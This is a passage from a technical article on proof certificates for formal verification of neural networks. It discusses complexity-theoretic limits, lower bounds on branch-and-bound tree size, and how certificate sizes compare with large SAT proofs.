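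One of them uses pairs of neurons in which either neuron can be inactive, but not both at once. A verifier that looks at each neuron separately misses this connection and may have to split many times. Researchers could gradually increase the number of pairs and record the certificate at each step. They would have to start small, because Marabou solved only 2 of the 14 test queries of this kind within 600 seconds.

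The other construction isolates the effect of network size. Its first layers map every allowed input to the same point, so the rest of the network can be made arbitrarily large without changing the answer. Marabou solved all five queries of this kind in an average of 5.6 seconds. Measuring certificates might require switching off Marabou's preprocessing, which could settle such a query before recording starts. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers but did not measure any certificates.

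### What short certificates for every query would imply

In the worst case, the obstacle is how fast the certificate grows with the size of the query. Complexity theory describes this growth using two classes of yes-or-no questions. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains the questions where every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's size and the checking time are limited by a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube.

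Deciding whether a query is SAT is an NP problem, because a bad input is a short certificate. The problem is also NP-complete, so every other NP problem can be translated into it efficiently. If every UNSAT query had a short certificate too, then every "no" answer to an NP problem would also have one, namely the certificate that the translated query is UNSAT. NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

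The argument applies to every certificate format, including compact ones, because it doesn't depend on the certificate being a tree or a vector. A compact certificate may not be quick to check.

A verifier needs exponential time to write a detailed certificate with exponentially many vectors. Any lower bound on the size of such certificates is therefore also a lower bound on the running time of every verifier that produces them, so their exponential size does not show that certificates grow faster than solving time.

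### When splitting on single variables is not enough

Researchers have proved that, with particular proof methods, some problems need enormous proofs whether or not NP = coNP. Several of these results concern branch and bound for integer programs, which splits a problem into cases much as a network verifier does.

*Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) has an example with an especially simple proof. The problem consists of m separate blocks, and a split can only fix a single variable, which belongs to one block. In each block, the linear relaxation promises a better value than any whole-number solution can reach. The solver cannot settle the problem at the root, so it has to split, and each side of the split still has to contain a complete tree for the other m − 1 blocks. If N(m) is the number of nodes for m blocks, then

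N(m) ≥ 1 + 2 · N(m − 1), with N(0) = 1,

which gives at least 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. For 20 blocks, this is 2,097,151. A single block needs at least three nodes. If three were enough, a method that solved the blocks separately would need only 60 for all 20.

The same thing can happen in a small neural network. Suppose a network has m inputs between −1 and 1. Each input x goes to two ReLU neurons, one receiving x and the other −x. Their outputs add up to |x|, and the network's output y is the sum of |x| over all m inputs. The largest possible y is m, so the query y ≥ m + ½ is UNSAT.

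This does not follow from Marabou's linear equations and bounds. At x = 0 they allow both neurons in a pair to output 1, so an undecided pair can contribute 2 to the output instead of 1. Lemmas can settle the last undecided pair without a split, but while two or more pairs are undecided, no bound gets tighter and no contradiction appears. Every leaf must therefore fix the sign of at least m − 1 inputs. There are 2^m combinations of signs and a leaf covers at most two, so the tree has at least 2^(m−1) leaves.

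With 20 inputs and 40 neurons, this means about 524,000 leaves, which take up 340 megabytes if each stores one dense vector. With 40 inputs and 80 neurons, it means about 550 billion leaves and 700 terabytes. Clause learning, as in PICID, does not help here, because each contradiction depends on the phases in at least m − 1 pairs and rules out only two combinations of signs.

Adding one kind of bound makes the whole tree unnecessary. For a ReLU whose input b lies between −1 and 1, the output is at most (b + 1)/2. This limits the sum in each pair to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, so y is at most m. APTPchecker's constraints for an undecided neuron already imply this bound, so its solver can settle the root of the tree with one linear problem.

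Whether certificates grow faster than solving time therefore also depends on the solver. Marabou's proof mode would have to visit all the leaves, so its solving time would grow as fast as its certificate. A verifier that uses the additional bound would answer at once, and compared with that verifier's solving time, the Marabou certificate grows exponentially. Isac and colleagues want to extend their certificates to the methods that derive such bounds, but they expect this to be more complex because the certificate would have to prove each linear bound on a nonlinear function.

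### Lower bounds for stronger methods

*General* splits, which divide the problem by a weighted sum of several variables instead of by a single one, can also shrink a tree. Dey and Shah (2021), in *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem*, cite problems that need exponentially large trees with single-variable splits but only polynomially large ones with general splits. They also prove that some production-planning problems need exponentially large trees even with general splits.

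Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, prove the same for a packing problem, a covering problem and a travelling-salesman problem. For another problem, based on a shape called the cross-polytope, they show that the tree stays exponentially large even when random noise changes the coefficients. Bad cases therefore do not always depend on exact coefficients, and can persist with the less regular coefficients found in real data.

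Tree size should also be judged against the length of the written problem, because a problem with a huge number of constraints takes a long time just to read. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2023) gives the first lower bound of this kind for general splits. It proves that for problems of length L, the tree has size at least 2 to the power of roughly L^(1/12). The exponent doubles only when L grows by a factor of 4,096, so the bound matters for very large L but is of little use for problems of practical size. The paper also shows that random logical formulas of a certain kind almost always need very large trees.

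SAT proofs have a similar limit. Resolution is the rule of inference behind clause learning, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some simple formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. These formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. DRAT allows additional steps that make short proofs of the same formulas possible, just as a richer format made a small certificate possible in the network example.

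None of these theorems is specifically about neural networks, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case. The number of inputs seems to matter a lot. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for shallow networks, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the rest of the problem, including the number of inputs, stays fixed.

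A geometric count makes this plausible. Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. With five inputs, 300 such boundaries create at most about 20 billion regions, so almost none of the roughly 10^90 combinations of neuron phases can occur. The count does not apply directly to the ACAS Xu networks, which also have five inputs and 300 neurons but have six hidden layers. In the network that adds up absolute values, the number of inputs grows with the number of neurons, and all 2^m combinations of signs do occur.

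### Why SAT proofs are so much larger

The largest SAT proofs fill hundreds of terabytes or more, while an average ACAS Xu certificate takes up at most 1.46 gigabytes. No network certificate in the minimization experiments could have been much larger than 16 gigabytes, because the verifier had to keep it in memory. Per second of solving, however, both kinds of solver produce about the same amount of proof:

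| Problem | Solving time | Certificate size | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, average query | 266 to 392 s | up to 1.46 GB | up to 3.7–5.5 |
| Cora, average query | 1,278 s | up to 1.38 GB | up to 1.1 |
| Van der Waerden number 312 | 0.46 CPU years | 25.9 TB, LRAT | 1.8 |
| Pythagorean triples, without splitting | 1.5 CPU years | almost 200 TB, DRAT | 4.2 |
| Schur number five | 14 CPU years | about 2 PB, uncompressed DRAT | 4.5 |

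The network figures assume dense vectors without minimization, so the real rates are probably lower. The ACAS Xu figure is a range, again because the share of solving time spent on SAT queries is unknown. The SAT figures come from different machines and formats, but these differences are far smaller than the gap in total size. The Schur proof is more than a million times as large as the average ACAS Xu certificate, and its solvers ran more than a million times as long.

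At the rates in the table, a network verifier that ran for 14 CPU years would produce 0.5 to 2.4 petabytes of certificates, or about 70 to 380 terabytes with greedy minimization. A run that used the full five hours allowed in the minimization experiments would produce at most about 100 gigabytes, even with unlimited memory.

The gap therefore comes mainly from the size of the runs researchers have attempted. The largest SAT proofs each settled a mathematical question, which justified years of computing time. Network verifiers are usually tested on hundreds of queries with a limit of minutes or hours each, and nobody appears to have run one for CPU years on a single query while recording a detailed certificate.
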